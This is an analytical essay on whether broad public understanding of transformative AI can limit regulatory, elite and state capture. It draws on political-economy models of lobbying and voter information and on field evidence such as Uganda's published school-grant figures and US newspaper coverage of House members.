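# Does Broad Public Understanding of Transformative AI Reduce the Risk of Capture?

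## Capture, public understanding and how one might limit the other

Capture occurs when rules, public money or state powers meant to serve the public come to serve a narrow group instead. The idea grew out of mid-twentieth-century studies of American regulatory agencies. Its best-known version is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Writers now apply the idea to transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual reasons for worry: the technology changes quickly, firms know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

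One proposed safeguard against capture is public understanding. On this view, people who understood the technology would notice when the rules governing it began to favour insiders, and would hold the responsible officials accountable. This is plausible, but "understanding" and "capture" can each mean several different things here.

### What counts as capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss give the most careful definition of regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly shifts its regulation, as written or as applied, away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to define the public interest clearly enough that evidence or argument could overturn the definition. They also have to show that policy shifted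 away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they have to show that the industry sought the shift and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Even the first requirement is hard to meet for AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts, mostly American, what regulation should achieve. The 17 interviews produced 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up nearly as often.

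Most allegations fail to show intent and action, though, because people infer both from the result. A policy may benefit an industry by accident, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of serving everyone. Almost any regulation redistributes income, so people who look for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss discuss a rule limiting cotton dust in American workplaces. Once the large textile firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier against newcomers. He may be right, but the rule might also have lasted because American law is hard to change, or because the public liked it.

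Commentary on AI often makes the same leap from motive or lobbying to capture. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, reasons from the AI company Anthropic's need to protect its revenue, which is evidence only of a motive. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of an American watchdog group, reports a jump in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. Neither finding shows that policy changed, or that it changed for the worse.

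The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, shows how high this bar is. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, treats the board as a clear case of capture because it never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. Carpenter and Moss agree that it comes closer than any other American case to meeting their test, but they still call proof of the airlines' causal role "elusive".

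A test that the textbook example cannot clearly pass may be too strict for practical use. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro (2012) offers a looser one. He separates capture as a description (the industry has great influence over the agency) from capture as an accusation (the agency has failed the public). Many protective statutes tell an agency to protect people as far as is reasonable, while firms generally want the lightest rules they can get. Shapiro therefore proposes a presumption that an agency that consistently adopts the firms' proposals is probably not doing its job, which puts the burden of explanation on the agency and the industry. This presumption works well as a warning sign, but where legislators have not yet written a protective statute, there is little to measure the agency against.

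Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the rules or start again. Capture can add rules or weaken them. Stigler had in mind established firms using regulation to keep rivals out. In "corrosive" capture, firms get rules loosened or weakly enforced.

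### Rules, money and the state

Besides rules, a small, well-placed group can take public money or programme benefits meant for many people. This is usually called elite capture. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers found in *Elite capture of foreign aid* that when aid reached countries that depend heavily on it, deposits from those countries rose sharply in offshore centres known for bank secrecy, but not in other financial centres. They put the implied leakage at around 7.5% of the aid.

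A group can also take control of the state's own powers. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *State Capture in Transition*, developed the idea of state capture in the 1990s to describe firms in the former Soviet bloc that paid officials to shape laws as they were being written. They called paying an official to bend an existing law administrative corruption. They drew on a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Where capture was widespread, the firms engaged in it grew more than twice as fast as other firms, while business as a whole grew at less than half the rate seen in low-capture countries. They argued that countries in transition were especially exposed because those countries were distributing property and rewriting their basic rules at the same time. *State Capture* (Saunders and Malone, 2025) uses a wider definition that doesn't require bribery and includes captors within the state,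 such as a ruling family or an army. The extreme case is power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain so much control that elections, courts and markets no longer check them.

People who speak of capture in the transition to transformative AI mostly mean capture of the rules, but they disagree about whether it would make those rules stricter or weaker. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI have in mind Stigler's version, in which leading developers back strict requirements, such as licences, that smaller rivals cannot meet. Most of the experts they interviewed instead feared weak regulation or none, though most did not think, in early 2024, that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the term, arguing that big business originated the AI rules and so had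 no need to capture them. The objection makes little difference under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which covers industry influence on the writing of a law as well as on its application.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, consider a wider range of mechanisms. They list 27, from lobbying to the framing of news stories, and find 249 instances in 100 news articles. The count depends heavily on judgement. Before conferring, the two people reading each article chose identical labels for 21 of the 100 articles and shared no label for 35. Birhane and colleagues do not try to measure how much capture occurs.

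The other meanings appear in more specialised writing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with the capture of benefits, and points out that residents paying higher power bills near data centres and workers replaced by AI are usually not the people who profit. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) warns that even public computing programmes can end up serving the favoured national companies that supply them. Researchers who study catastrophic risks tend to mean capture of the state. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people controlling advanced AI make all the important decisions. Some of the routes to that future are economic and need no plot, so they would not count as capture for Carpenter and Moss, who require intent, though the public would be no better off than if there had been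 a plot.

### What "understanding" could mean

The term "public understanding" covers four things. Technical literacy is knowing how a technology works and what it can do. Political knowledge is knowing who makes decisions about it, what they have decided and who benefits. Concern is how much a person worries about the subject, and salience is how much weight they give it relative to other issues when they vote or act.

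Suppose electricity bills have gone up on a street. An electrician who lives there can explain how a grid balances supply and demand but has never heard of the state commission that approves the rates. His neighbor, a retired bookkeeper, can't define a kilowatt-hour, but she reads the commission's filings and knows that the utility asked for the increase and which commissioners voted for it. A couple across the street are very worried about the bill but will base their votes in November on the schools. Their lodger will vote solely on electricity prices, but he blames the mayor, who has no say in them.

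A lesson on transformers would not help anyone on this street contest the increase. The bookkeeper is the closest to being able to, but even he needs a hearing where the commissioners have to listen to him. Institutions have to provide that hearing, however much people learn.

Polls on AI mostly measure concern. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. The figure doesn't show how many of them know who would write the regulation or would change their vote to get it.

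### From knowledge to enforcement

Public understanding can limit capture only if every step in a sequence succeeds. People first learn something relevant, form a preference about the rules, and rank it high enough to act on. They then act through a venue, a place where someone can make or contest the decision, such as a court, an agency, a legislature or a ballot. Finally, officials respond, and the response survives into enforcement after public attention has moved on.

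| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People learn | Knowledge of who decides and who gains rises, and lasts | It fades, or reaches only people who already followed the issue |
| They form a preference | Informed people want different rules from similar people who lack the information | Views follow party or habit whatever people learn |
| They rank it highly | People give something up for it, such as a vote for their usual party | Large majorities in polls, no effect on votes |
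| They act through a venue | Votes, lawsuits or petitions reach a body with power over the rule | Protest reaches bodies that cannot change it |
| Officials respond | Policy moves further where more people are informed | Policy moves just as far where few people are |
| The response survives | Budgets, inspections and penalties match the rule years later | Exemptions, delays and token fines |

Part of this sequence has a mathematical form. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, model an election between two parties, each of which announces a policy $x$. Voters are poor, middle-income or rich ($p$, $m$, $r$). In each class a fraction $\alpha$ is politically aware, and these voters weigh what each policy would do for them. Campaign spending sways the rest. A lobby of rich citizens offers both parties money on terms that depend on their policies.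 Each party then does best by choosing the policy that maximises

$$\beta_p\alpha_pU_p(x)+\beta_m\alpha_mU_m(x)+\beta_r(\alpha_r+\chi\ell G)\,U_r(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is a class's share of the population and $U$ its welfare, $\ell$ is the fraction of the rich who pay into the lobby, and $G$ is the party's chance of winning. The term $\chi$ is the power of campaign money, which rises with the share of unaware voters. If every voter is aware, $\chi$ falls to zero, the lobby has no extra weight, and the parties maximise the population's average welfare.

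This is the purest form of the hope that public understanding can limit capture, and it rests on several assumptions. The aware voters have political knowledge, but nobody in the model needs to know how anything works. Voters choose on a single policy, so they never have to rank it against others. Winning parties keep their promises, so nobody has to enforce them. The effect also depends on who becomes aware. If an information campaign reaches only the rich, $\alpha_r$ rises, and the rich can gain more weight directly than they lose as campaign money becomes less effective.

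Outside the model, the first link is already open to industry influence, because people have to learn about AI from someone. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, tried to shape how others understood AI's effects. A public that learned about AI from such hearings might answer factual questions correctly and still not know what to object to.

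The last link is the easiest to overlook. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records one interested man's prediction and does not prove that the commission went on to serve the railroads. But it does describe how public pressure could win a law without real supervision. More recently, Indonesia has required coal companies to sell part of their output at home at a set price. Saunders and Malone report that the penalties for refusing are low enough to make refusal easy, and capture by the coal industry is one suggested reason.

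### Rival explanations and the evidence that could separate them

If officials tighten a rule after the public becomes better informed, something other than public understanding may have moved them. A focusing event, a sudden accident or scandal, informs and alarms people at the same time, so knowledge and reform can increase together even if the knowledge did not cause the reform. The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010 killed eleven workers and exposed a regulator whose policies, in Shapiro's account, the oil industry had largely driven. To separate the effect of the shock from that of understanding, one could compare places that suffered similar shocks but had differently informed publics, or look for a well-informed public that won reform without a disaster.

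Elites may also disagree among themselves. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues described AI firms with differing and sometimes opposed aims, and a divided industry is easier to regulate. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's formula, a smaller $\ell$ reduces the lobby's weight even when voters know no more than before. Evidence of this would be reform that follows a split among firms while public attention stays flat.

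The effect of organised intermediaries is harder to separate from that of public understanding. These are the journalists, scientists and campaign groups that follow an issue closely and alert everyone else. Shapiro credits such groups, along with politicians who take up the cause of unorganised citizens to win votes, with protections that industry strongly opposed. If intermediaries are mainly responsible for these protections, the public may need little more than a simple cue, such as an endorsement from a body it trusts, and broad understanding would matter much less than a few well-funded specialists. But a threat to alert the public works only if the public would respond, and business may lose power as an issue gets more public attention. The two explanations overlap, so the useful comparison is between places with similar intermediaries but differently informed citizens.

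No single kind of evidence covers the whole sequence. Formal models identify the assumptions the argument needs, but can't establish whether they hold. Field trials, in which researchers inform some voters and not others, come closest to isolating cause and effect, though usually in local elections and over a short period. Carpenter and Moss note that this kind of inference is most often impossible for the writing of national rules. Histories of nuclear energy, the early internet or financial derivatives can follow a rule into enforcement, but there are few such cases and the outcome of each has many causes. Surveys measure only what people know, want and say they care about. Trials of citizens' panels and study circles test whether people can learn and deliberate, but often no official is bound to act on the result. AI policy since 2023 bears on the question most directly, though many of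 its rules are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

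## What models of lobbying and attention predict

Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have built models to explain why democratic governments so often favour a small industry over a much larger public. Nearly all of these models include voters' ignorance, but usually as one of several things that would have to change before the public could win.

### Why voters stay uninformed

The usual starting point is the argument for rational ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs 1957). Political information benefits a voter only if it leads her to pick a better party and her vote then decides the election. Suppose the better party would be worth $1,000 to her and the chance that her vote is decisive is one in ten million. Finding out which party is better then has an expected value of a hundredth of a cent, which is too little to justify a minute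 of reading.

If most people were informed, parties would have to follow the majority's interests or lose office. But each person would benefit from the resulting policies whether or not she was informed herself, so each leaves the work to others. Governments solve the same problem for national defence by taxing everyone. Downs thought they couldn't similarly force people to become informed about politics, because nobody agrees on how much a citizen should know or how to measure it.

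The calculation counts only the voter's own gain. Someone who cares how a policy will affect millions of other people has far more at stake, even if her vote is just as unlikely to matter. Downs also acknowledged that some people enjoy being informed, and that everyone picks up "free" information from conversation, newspapers and the radio. Most voters would then know only what reaches them without effort about a new technology, and other people can pay to influence that. Downs expected "persuaders" to supply uncertain voters with true but one-sided facts, giving people with money more influence than their own votes do.

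Lobbying takes much more knowledge than voting. A lobbyist has to design a policy, answer rivals' objections and recognise an acceptable compromise. That effort is worthwhile only for people with a lot at stake in one area, usually those who earn their living there. A household gets its income from one or two sources but spends it on hundreds of things. A tariff that makes a sugar grower rich may therefore cost each of his customers a few dollars a year, so only the grower studies it.

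### Why small groups organise more easily

Even customers who knew all about the tariff might do nothing. Olson (2008) explains why in *collective action*, an encyclopedia entry that restates his 1965 theory. If an industry has two equal firms, each gets half of whatever its own lobbying wins for the industry, which may be reason enough to lobby. With ten firms each gets a tenth, and with a million beneficiaries each gets a millionth, so members of large groups have much less reason to act. Large groups that stay organised usually offer members something outsiders can't have, such as insurance or professional certification, or make membership a condition of getting work. Consumers have no such incentives to organise, and Olson knew of no major country where most of them belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers.

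Size can also help a group. Oliver (2014) points out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. A student demonstration needs only a minimum number of willing participants, which a large university is more likely to have than a small one. Women and Black Americans have built far larger movements than many small groups with grievances. Olson's argument establishes only that most members of a large public will not contribute, and the few who do may still contribute enough.

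In Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation, voters are uninformed and producers are well organised. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians with campaign money, jobs and help turning out voters. Firms can seek subsidies, price controls, limits on substitute products or barriers to new competitors. Stigler thought they would often prefer barriers, since new competitors would take a share of any subsidy.

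His evidence was thin. He found, for instance, that American states in the 1930s set stricter limits on truck weights where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese note that states with short hauls may have been more crowded, which would make heavy trucks more dangerous there. The theory also fitted badly with the next decade or so, when the United States deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry had opposed. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory so that regulators weigh support from consumers against support from industry.

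Stigler saw little use in exposing or scolding captured regulators. He thought the Interstate Commerce Commission would keep favouring the railways until its political support changed. If he was right, public understanding can reduce capture only by changing what officials stand to gain or lose.

### Informed votes against campaign money

Later models add voters' knowledge to that calculation. Like Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, the one in Baron's (1994) *Electoral Competition with Informed and Uninformed Voters* has informed voters, who judge policies, and uninformed voters, who are swayed by campaign spending. Candidates raise the money by offering policies that interest groups want, but they lose informed votes by doing so.

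A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a rule favours an industry. A party that backs the rule loses 0.5% of informed voters, but the industry's money wins it 0.3% of uninformed voters. If $I$ is the informed share of the electorate, the party gains by siding with the industry when

$$0.3\,(1-I) > 0.5\,I$$

which is true whenever $I$ is below 37.5%. In an electorate of a million people of whom 30% are informed, the party loses 1,500 votes and gains 2,100. If half are informed, it loses 2,500 and gains 1,500, so it drops the rule.

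Now suppose that informed voters know just as much but care less, and only 0.1% of them would switch parties over the rule. With half the electorate informed, the party loses 500 votes and still gains 1,500. The threshold rises to 75%, so twice as many people would have to be informed to make up for their weaker interest.

Knowledge and salience therefore multiply each other's effect. Ponzetto (2010), in *Political Economics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general form, in which candidates weigh each group of voters by

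$$\lambda\,\varphi\,\theta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the group's share of the electorate, $\varphi$ is how readily its members switch between parties, and $\theta$ is the probability that a member is informed. If no one in the group is informed, or no one would ever switch, the group has no weight. In this model, a campaign changes nothing if it teaches people about an issue that will never change their vote, or if it alarms people who can't tell which party backs the rule.

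In the example the industry's money is a fixed amount. Grossman and Helpman (1996), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, let the lobby choose how much to offer and make the offer depend on the party's policy. To get a party to adopt policy $p$ instead of $p^*$, the policy that informed voters like best, a single lobby has to contribute at least

$$C=\frac{I f}{(1-I)\,h}\,\bigl[W(p^*)-W(p)\bigr]$$

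$W$ is the average welfare of informed voters, $f$ measures how many of them switch when a policy makes them worse off, and $h$ measures how many uninformed voters each unit of money wins. Under this formula, the price of a policy rises sixteenfold when the informed share rises from 20% to 80%, but an industry with enough at stake may still pay it. As in Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, money becomes useless only when everyone is informed. Until then, the industry settles for a less favorable policy as more voters become informed. In Grossman and Helpman's example of a polluting industry, voters would do best with a tax equal to the damage that each unit of output causes, but the lobby gets a lower tax, and perhaps even a subsidy.

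In their model, universal lobby membership could also prevent capture. If every voter belonged to exactly one lobby, and informed voters were a representative sample of the electorate, policy would serve voters as a whole however few were informed. Olson's argument is a reason to doubt that this could happen, since the unemployed and most consumers have no lobby.

Baron reached a more hopeful result for policies that affect everyone. In his model, candidates adopt the position of the median informed voter, and contributions fall to zero. His lobbies take the candidates' positions as given and donate only to help a favourite win, whereas Grossman and Helpman's lobbies can also pay candidates to change position. The prediction therefore depends largely on whether lobbies can make donations conditional on a candidate's position. Grossman and Helpman think they can, even without an explicit bargain.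 For example, a candidate who supports gun control does not expect a donation from the National Rifle Association.

In all these models, the knowledge that matters is political. Technical literacy helps only to the extent that it lets a voter work out how a party's position would affect her.

### Quiet politics

In the election models, informed voters' readiness to switch is fixed. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's account of business power centres on how this readiness varies between issues. His 2011 book, which the review *Quiet politics* summarises, compares the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against strong political opposition and whichever parties governed.

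Culpepper's explanation is that few voters cared. On such issues managers can rely on skilled lobbying and on the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise, and they sit on the committees that draft the rules. A former chief executive chaired the Dutch Peters Committee of 1997, which had members from the association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange, but none from the unions. Dutch companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. The committee gave managers what they most wanted by leaving the companies' takeover defences in place, although scholars of corporate finance treat it as a failure of self-regulation.

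These advantages shrink once voters care about an issue, because reporters then have reason to learn the details and parties to compete over them. In Culpepper's words, "business power goes down as political salience goes up". *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) gives an example from Switzerland. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers had earned even where they had plainly failed. Campaigners gathered the 100,000 signatures needed for a referendum on executive pay, and in 2013 67.9% of voters approved it despite opposition from business.

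*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021), published ten years after the book, considers how well its argument has survived the rise of populism. Populist parties attack experts and elites, which weakens two of the resources that businesses use in private negotiations. Businesses have also become more divided. When the British government made clear after the financial crisis that it would impose structural reforms on large banks, each bank fought for its own position. But private deals have continued. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government put punishing taxes on foreign banks while keeping its understandings with German carmakers.

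Culpepper worried more about news audiences becoming fragmented. Voters can discipline a government only on the few issues they have attention for, and only if the government believes they are watching. The media make this possible, provided that people get broadly the same news. If audiences follow entirely different stories, an issue can be prominent in one audience and unknown in another, which leaves business less constrained.

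Morgan and Ibsen object that organised actors create salience, rather than it being a property that issues simply have. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. After the Conservatives won in 2015 on a promise to hold a referendum, membership of the European Union came to dominate British politics. Culpepper replies that voters in most places care about some issues, such as immigration and income tax, even if the level of concern varies. That seems right for long-standing issues, but a new technology has no settled place in politics, so organised actors have more room to decide how much attention it gets.

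Industry can be one of those actors. German banks, facing stricter European capital requirements, persuaded other businesses and the unions that the rules would cut lending to small firms. The banks deliberately drew public attention to a technical matter and got the requirements loosened. In Switzerland, businesses warned that a higher inheritance tax would drive away investment, and voters rejected the tax by a wide margin. British businesses gave similar warnings before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and lost, although most economists also expected economic damage. So public attention gives business's opponents a better chance, but it doesn't determine who will win or whether voters will judge a warning on its merits.

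The line between quiet and noisy politics may also be less sharp than Culpepper's account implies. Bell (2025) interviewed executives who manage government relations for large Australian firms for *The public interest requirement in quiet business politics and noisy business politics*. He concluded that even private lobbying has to appeal to the public interest, because ministers are thinking about the next election. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to describe their work this way, but the finding fits the election models, in which a party considers the votes it might lose even before any voter complains.

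### When more information fails or backfires

Better-informed voters are sometimes worse off, because politicians adapt to what voters can see. This runs against the long-held hope that informed voters will hold politicians to account. It also runs against a research tradition, described in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014), that judges democracies by how competent their voters are.

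*The Political Economy of Mass Media* (Prat and Strömberg, 2011) explains a 2005 model by the economist Andrea Prat in which voters can be worse off for seeing what a politician does. The model distinguishes information about a politician's actions from information about a policy's consequences. Suppose a minister has private evidence suggesting that a popular safety rule would do harm. If voters will judge her by the results, she has reason to use the evidence and reject the rule. But if they see her decision long before the results, she has reason to do what they expect of a competent minister and approve it. Voters then get a worse policy, and they can't tell good ministers from bad ones because all of them behave alike.

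The danger grows with the delay between a decision and its visible effects. Prat and Strömberg therefore accept some secrecy while officials are still deciding, as long as everything becomes public later. Sweden, which has the world's oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out. But the model leaves out lobbyists, who can have the most influence before a decision. A rule can keep officials' advice private for a time without hiding which companies they met.

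Prat and Strömberg also argue that politicians with many tasks will put their effort into the ones voters hear about, even if others matter more. But they conclude that more information is good for voters except in a few well-defined cases.

In a model that Timothy Besley and Prat published in 2006, the information never arrives. A politician has done badly and $n$ media outlets all have proof of it. An outlet that publishes while the others stay silent earns the whole audience revenue $a$. To silence the press, the politician must therefore pay every outlet as if it alone had the story. Because it may be hard to pass money or favours to an outlet, each unit of benefit costs the politician $\tau$. She buys silence only if her gain from staying in office, $r$, is greater than the total cost:

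$$n\tau a < r$$

If the story is worth \$2 million, office is worth \$10 million and $\tau$ is 1, silencing four outlets costs \$8 million and is worthwhile, but silencing six costs \$12 million and is not. Voters in this model are perfectly rational, but they can't act on a story that no outlet prints.

Prat and Strömberg support the model with John McMillan and Pablo Zoido's analysis of bribery records from Peru in the 1990s. President Alberto Fujimori's security chief paid less than \$300,000 a month for a majority in Congress and about \$250,000 for friendly judges, but more than \$3 million for the television channels. One small cable channel refused his money and later broadcast a video of him bribing a politician, which brought down the government. Companies can capture the media too. In Italy, newspapers gave more coverage to companies that bought more advertising from them, though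 this correlation doesn't prove that the advertising caused the coverage.

Public interest in a subject gives some protection here, because it raises $a$ and therefore the payment needed to keep an outlet silent. But two assumptions may overstate how safe the press is from capture. The first is that all outlets have the same evidence. On a technical subject, a single reporter may have the only document, and then one payment is enough to suppress the story. The second is that everyone turns to whichever outlet publishes the story, which Culpepper doubted would happen once audiences had separated.

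Capture can also happen without bribes or hidden facts. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for the process by which regulators come to see the world as their industry does. He focused mainly on finance and argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, people of higher status and people they meet socially. Culturally captured regulators sincerely believe that what suits the industry serves the public, so disclosing payments and meetings may reveal nothing improper.

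It is hard to prove that an industry has shaped its regulators' outlook, since they may agree with it simply because it is right. If industries do have this influence, general education about a technology may not help much, because people who learn about it from the industry's own experts could take on the same outlook. They would need to hear from informed people outside the industry.

### Fire alarms

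Rational ignorance would matter less if a few people could keep watch for everyone else. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, proposed that the US Congress oversees government agencies in roughly this way. Legislators could run "police patrols", searching agencies' work for mistakes, but this takes a lot of time and most of the work will be in order. They can spend less effort by setting up "fire alarms", procedures that let affected citizens and groups see what an agency is doing and complain to Congress. A legislator who seems to be neglecting an agency may be waiting for someone to complain. Congress also does a great deal of routine oversight that no complaint prompted, so the theory describes only part of its work.

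An alarm is useful only if legislators can believe it, and the people who raise alarms have interests of their own. A company can complain that a safety rule will ruin it as easily as a campaign group can complain that the rule is too weak. We therefore can't take for granted that oversight will stop expert officials from misleading legislators, or that officials will always mislead them. According to Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, some scholars had assumed the first and others the second. An alarm is more believable when legislators can check it, or when the group that raised it stands to lose something if it is wrong.

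If Olson is right, industries will probably have more groups sounding alarms for them than the public will. Oliver's point about large groups makes this less of an obstacle, since one well-staffed watchdog may be enough and only a small fraction of the public has to fund it. Everyone else then needs only a cue about whose warning to trust. Surveys can test how well voters use such cues.

In the worked example, an alarm would have to make backing the industry's rule lose the party more votes than it gains. Suppose that 30% of a million voters are informed and 0.1% of those would switch their vote over the rule. The party then loses 300 votes by backing it and gains 2,100. If a trusted group's warning raises the informed share to 50%, and the share of informed voters who would switch to 0.5%, the party loses 2,500 votes and gains 1,500. A party that expects such a warning and expects voters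 to respond may refuse the industry in advance, so the group could protect the public on matters that most voters never hear about.

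## Field trials and natural experiments on informing the public

The election models assume that informed voters act on what they know. Researchers can test this by comparing people or places that received different information but were otherwise alike. The most famous such comparison comes from primary schools in Uganda.

### School grants in Uganda

In the 1990s Uganda's central government paid a grant for each primary school pupil to cover teaching materials, upkeep and other non-wage costs, and sent the money through district governments. A 1996 survey of 250 randomly chosen schools compared what they had received with what the central government had paid out for them. The average school had received 24% of its grant for 1995, and at least half the schools had received nothing. Reinikka and Svensson (2005) report in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* that local officials and politicians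 captured most of the money, and that schools in poorer communities lost more of it.

The government responded by publishing the amount it sent to each district every month in national newspapers and their local-language editions. A follow-up survey in 2002 found that the average school had received 82% of its grant for 2001, up from 24% in the earlier survey.

Something other than the newspapers could have caused that fall, so Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from the nearest place to buy a newspaper. If the published figures mattered, schools near an outlet should have gained more than remote ones, and only after the campaign began. They tested head teachers on the grant formula and on when the government released the money, and found that those farther from an outlet knew less. They then estimated how funding changed with the part of a head teacher's knowledge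 that distance could predict. Using all of that knowledge would have been misleading, because an energetic head teacher might both learn the rules and be good at extracting money. They estimated that one standard deviation more knowledge added 44 percentage points to a school's gain in funding.

A simpler version of the comparison leaves out the knowledge test:

$$\Delta s_i=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\ln(1+d_i)+e_i$$

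Here $\Delta s_i$ is the change between 1995 and 2001 in the share of its grant that school $i$ received, $d_i$ is its distance from an outlet in kilometres, and $e_i$ is everything else particular to the school. In their reanalysis of the data, *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, Kuecken and Valfort (2015) estimated $\gamma_1$ at about −6.8 after allowing for changes in local living standards. By that estimate, a school next door to an outlet gained about 16 percentage points more than one ten kilometres away. Between 1991 and 1995, before the campaign, distance made no detectable difference.

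But the average school gained 58 points, and most of that gain is in $\gamma_0$, which includes whatever raised the share at near and remote schools alike. The newspapers may have caused some of it, because an official who couldn't tell which head teachers had seen the figures might have paid remote schools too. The rest could have come from other changes in Uganda during those six years.

Hubbard (2007) points out in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* that a great deal else changed. The central government had been paying districts a lump sum that they did not have to account for item by item, but it began paying each grant into its own bank account. In 1997 it abolished compulsory school fees, which nearly doubled enrolment and made the grant a much larger part of school budgets. Parents across the country knew that the government was now supposed to pay. Foreign donors made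 aid conditional on the money reaching schools, and the education ministry audited its path there. In 2004 Reinikka and Svensson credited the campaign with nearly 75% of the improvement. They dropped the figure from later papers, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

Hubbard also calculated the losses in shillings, not just as a share of the grant. The grant grew from roughly 8 billion shillings in 1995 to 39 billion in 2001, so although officials were taking a much smaller share, the amount that went missing fell by only 12% after inflation. He accepts that it would probably have risen without the new safeguards, and he thinks information was probably necessary for the improvement but not sufficient.

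Reforms that helped every school equally can't explain why schools near newspaper outlets gained more, but free schooling might. Once fees were abolished, every school had more reason to demand its grant, and schools near outlets tended to be in richer, less remote places where people were better able to press officials. Kuecken and Valfort tested this by controlling for seven local characteristics, one at a time. The effect of distance held up well against most of them, but it shrank from 6.8 to 3.9 when they controlled for the area's earlier wealth and to 4.9 for distance from a town. They still count both results as statistically significant, but only because they set an unusually lenient threshold of 15%.

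Kuecken and Valfort's replication confirms that capture fell more where newspapers were easier to get, but it doesn't support the original claim that pupils also learned more as a result. The claim that enrolment rose holds only when exam records replace head teachers' figures. They could not rebuild the 1995 measure of capture because the raw survey answers were no longer readily available. Publishing the figures probably helped some schools recover money, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the national improvement it caused.

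### Newspapers and legislators

Uganda's campaign concerned one grant, whereas *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) studied the effect of newspapers covering a politician closely for years. Reporters may prefer interesting politicians, and newspapers may sell best where people already follow politics, so simply comparing well-covered politicians with neglected ones would not isolate the effect of coverage. Snyder and Strömberg instead used the mismatch between newspaper markets and US House districts. Newspapers sell around cities, while district borders follow population counts and party bargaining. A newspaper writes a lot about a district's member if most of its readers live there, but little about any member if its readers are spread over ten districts.

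They measured the fit between newspapers and a district as

$$\text{Congruence}=\sum_m \text{MarketShare}_m\times\text{ReaderShare}_m$$

where the first term is newspaper $m$'s share of all newspapers sold in the area, and the second is the share of that newspaper's readers who live in the district. Suppose a local daily has 60% of sales and 90% of its readers in the district, while a big-city paper has the other 40% of sales and only 10% of its readers there. Congruence is then 0.54 plus 0.04, or 0.58.

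Going from no fit to a perfect fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts added about 50 articles to the 100 or so that a typical newspaper printed about its House member. It also raised the chance that a voter could name a House candidate by about 28 percentage points, in surveys where only 31% of people could. That is roughly the gap between voters who left school after the elementary grades and voters with some college education. The same voters were no better at naming their senators or saying which party controlled the House, so the result doesn't seem to come from newspapers selling better among people interested in politics. It also held when Snyder and Strömberg looked only at counties that redistricting had moved into a better- or worse-covered district.

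Members with a perfect fit also appeared as witnesses before congressional committees 46% more often, usually to ask for something for their district, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records was about a quarter smaller among them. Federal spending per person was about 10% higher in counties with a perfect fit. The spending result is the weakest. When Snyder and Strömberg relied on redistricting alone, the difference fell to between 3% and 5% and was barely distinguishable from zero, perhaps because most spending in a given year follows from earlier decisions.

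All these figures compare districts at opposite ends of the scale, but few districts are near either end. The average score was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the difference between two districts one standard deviation apart would be about a quarter as large.

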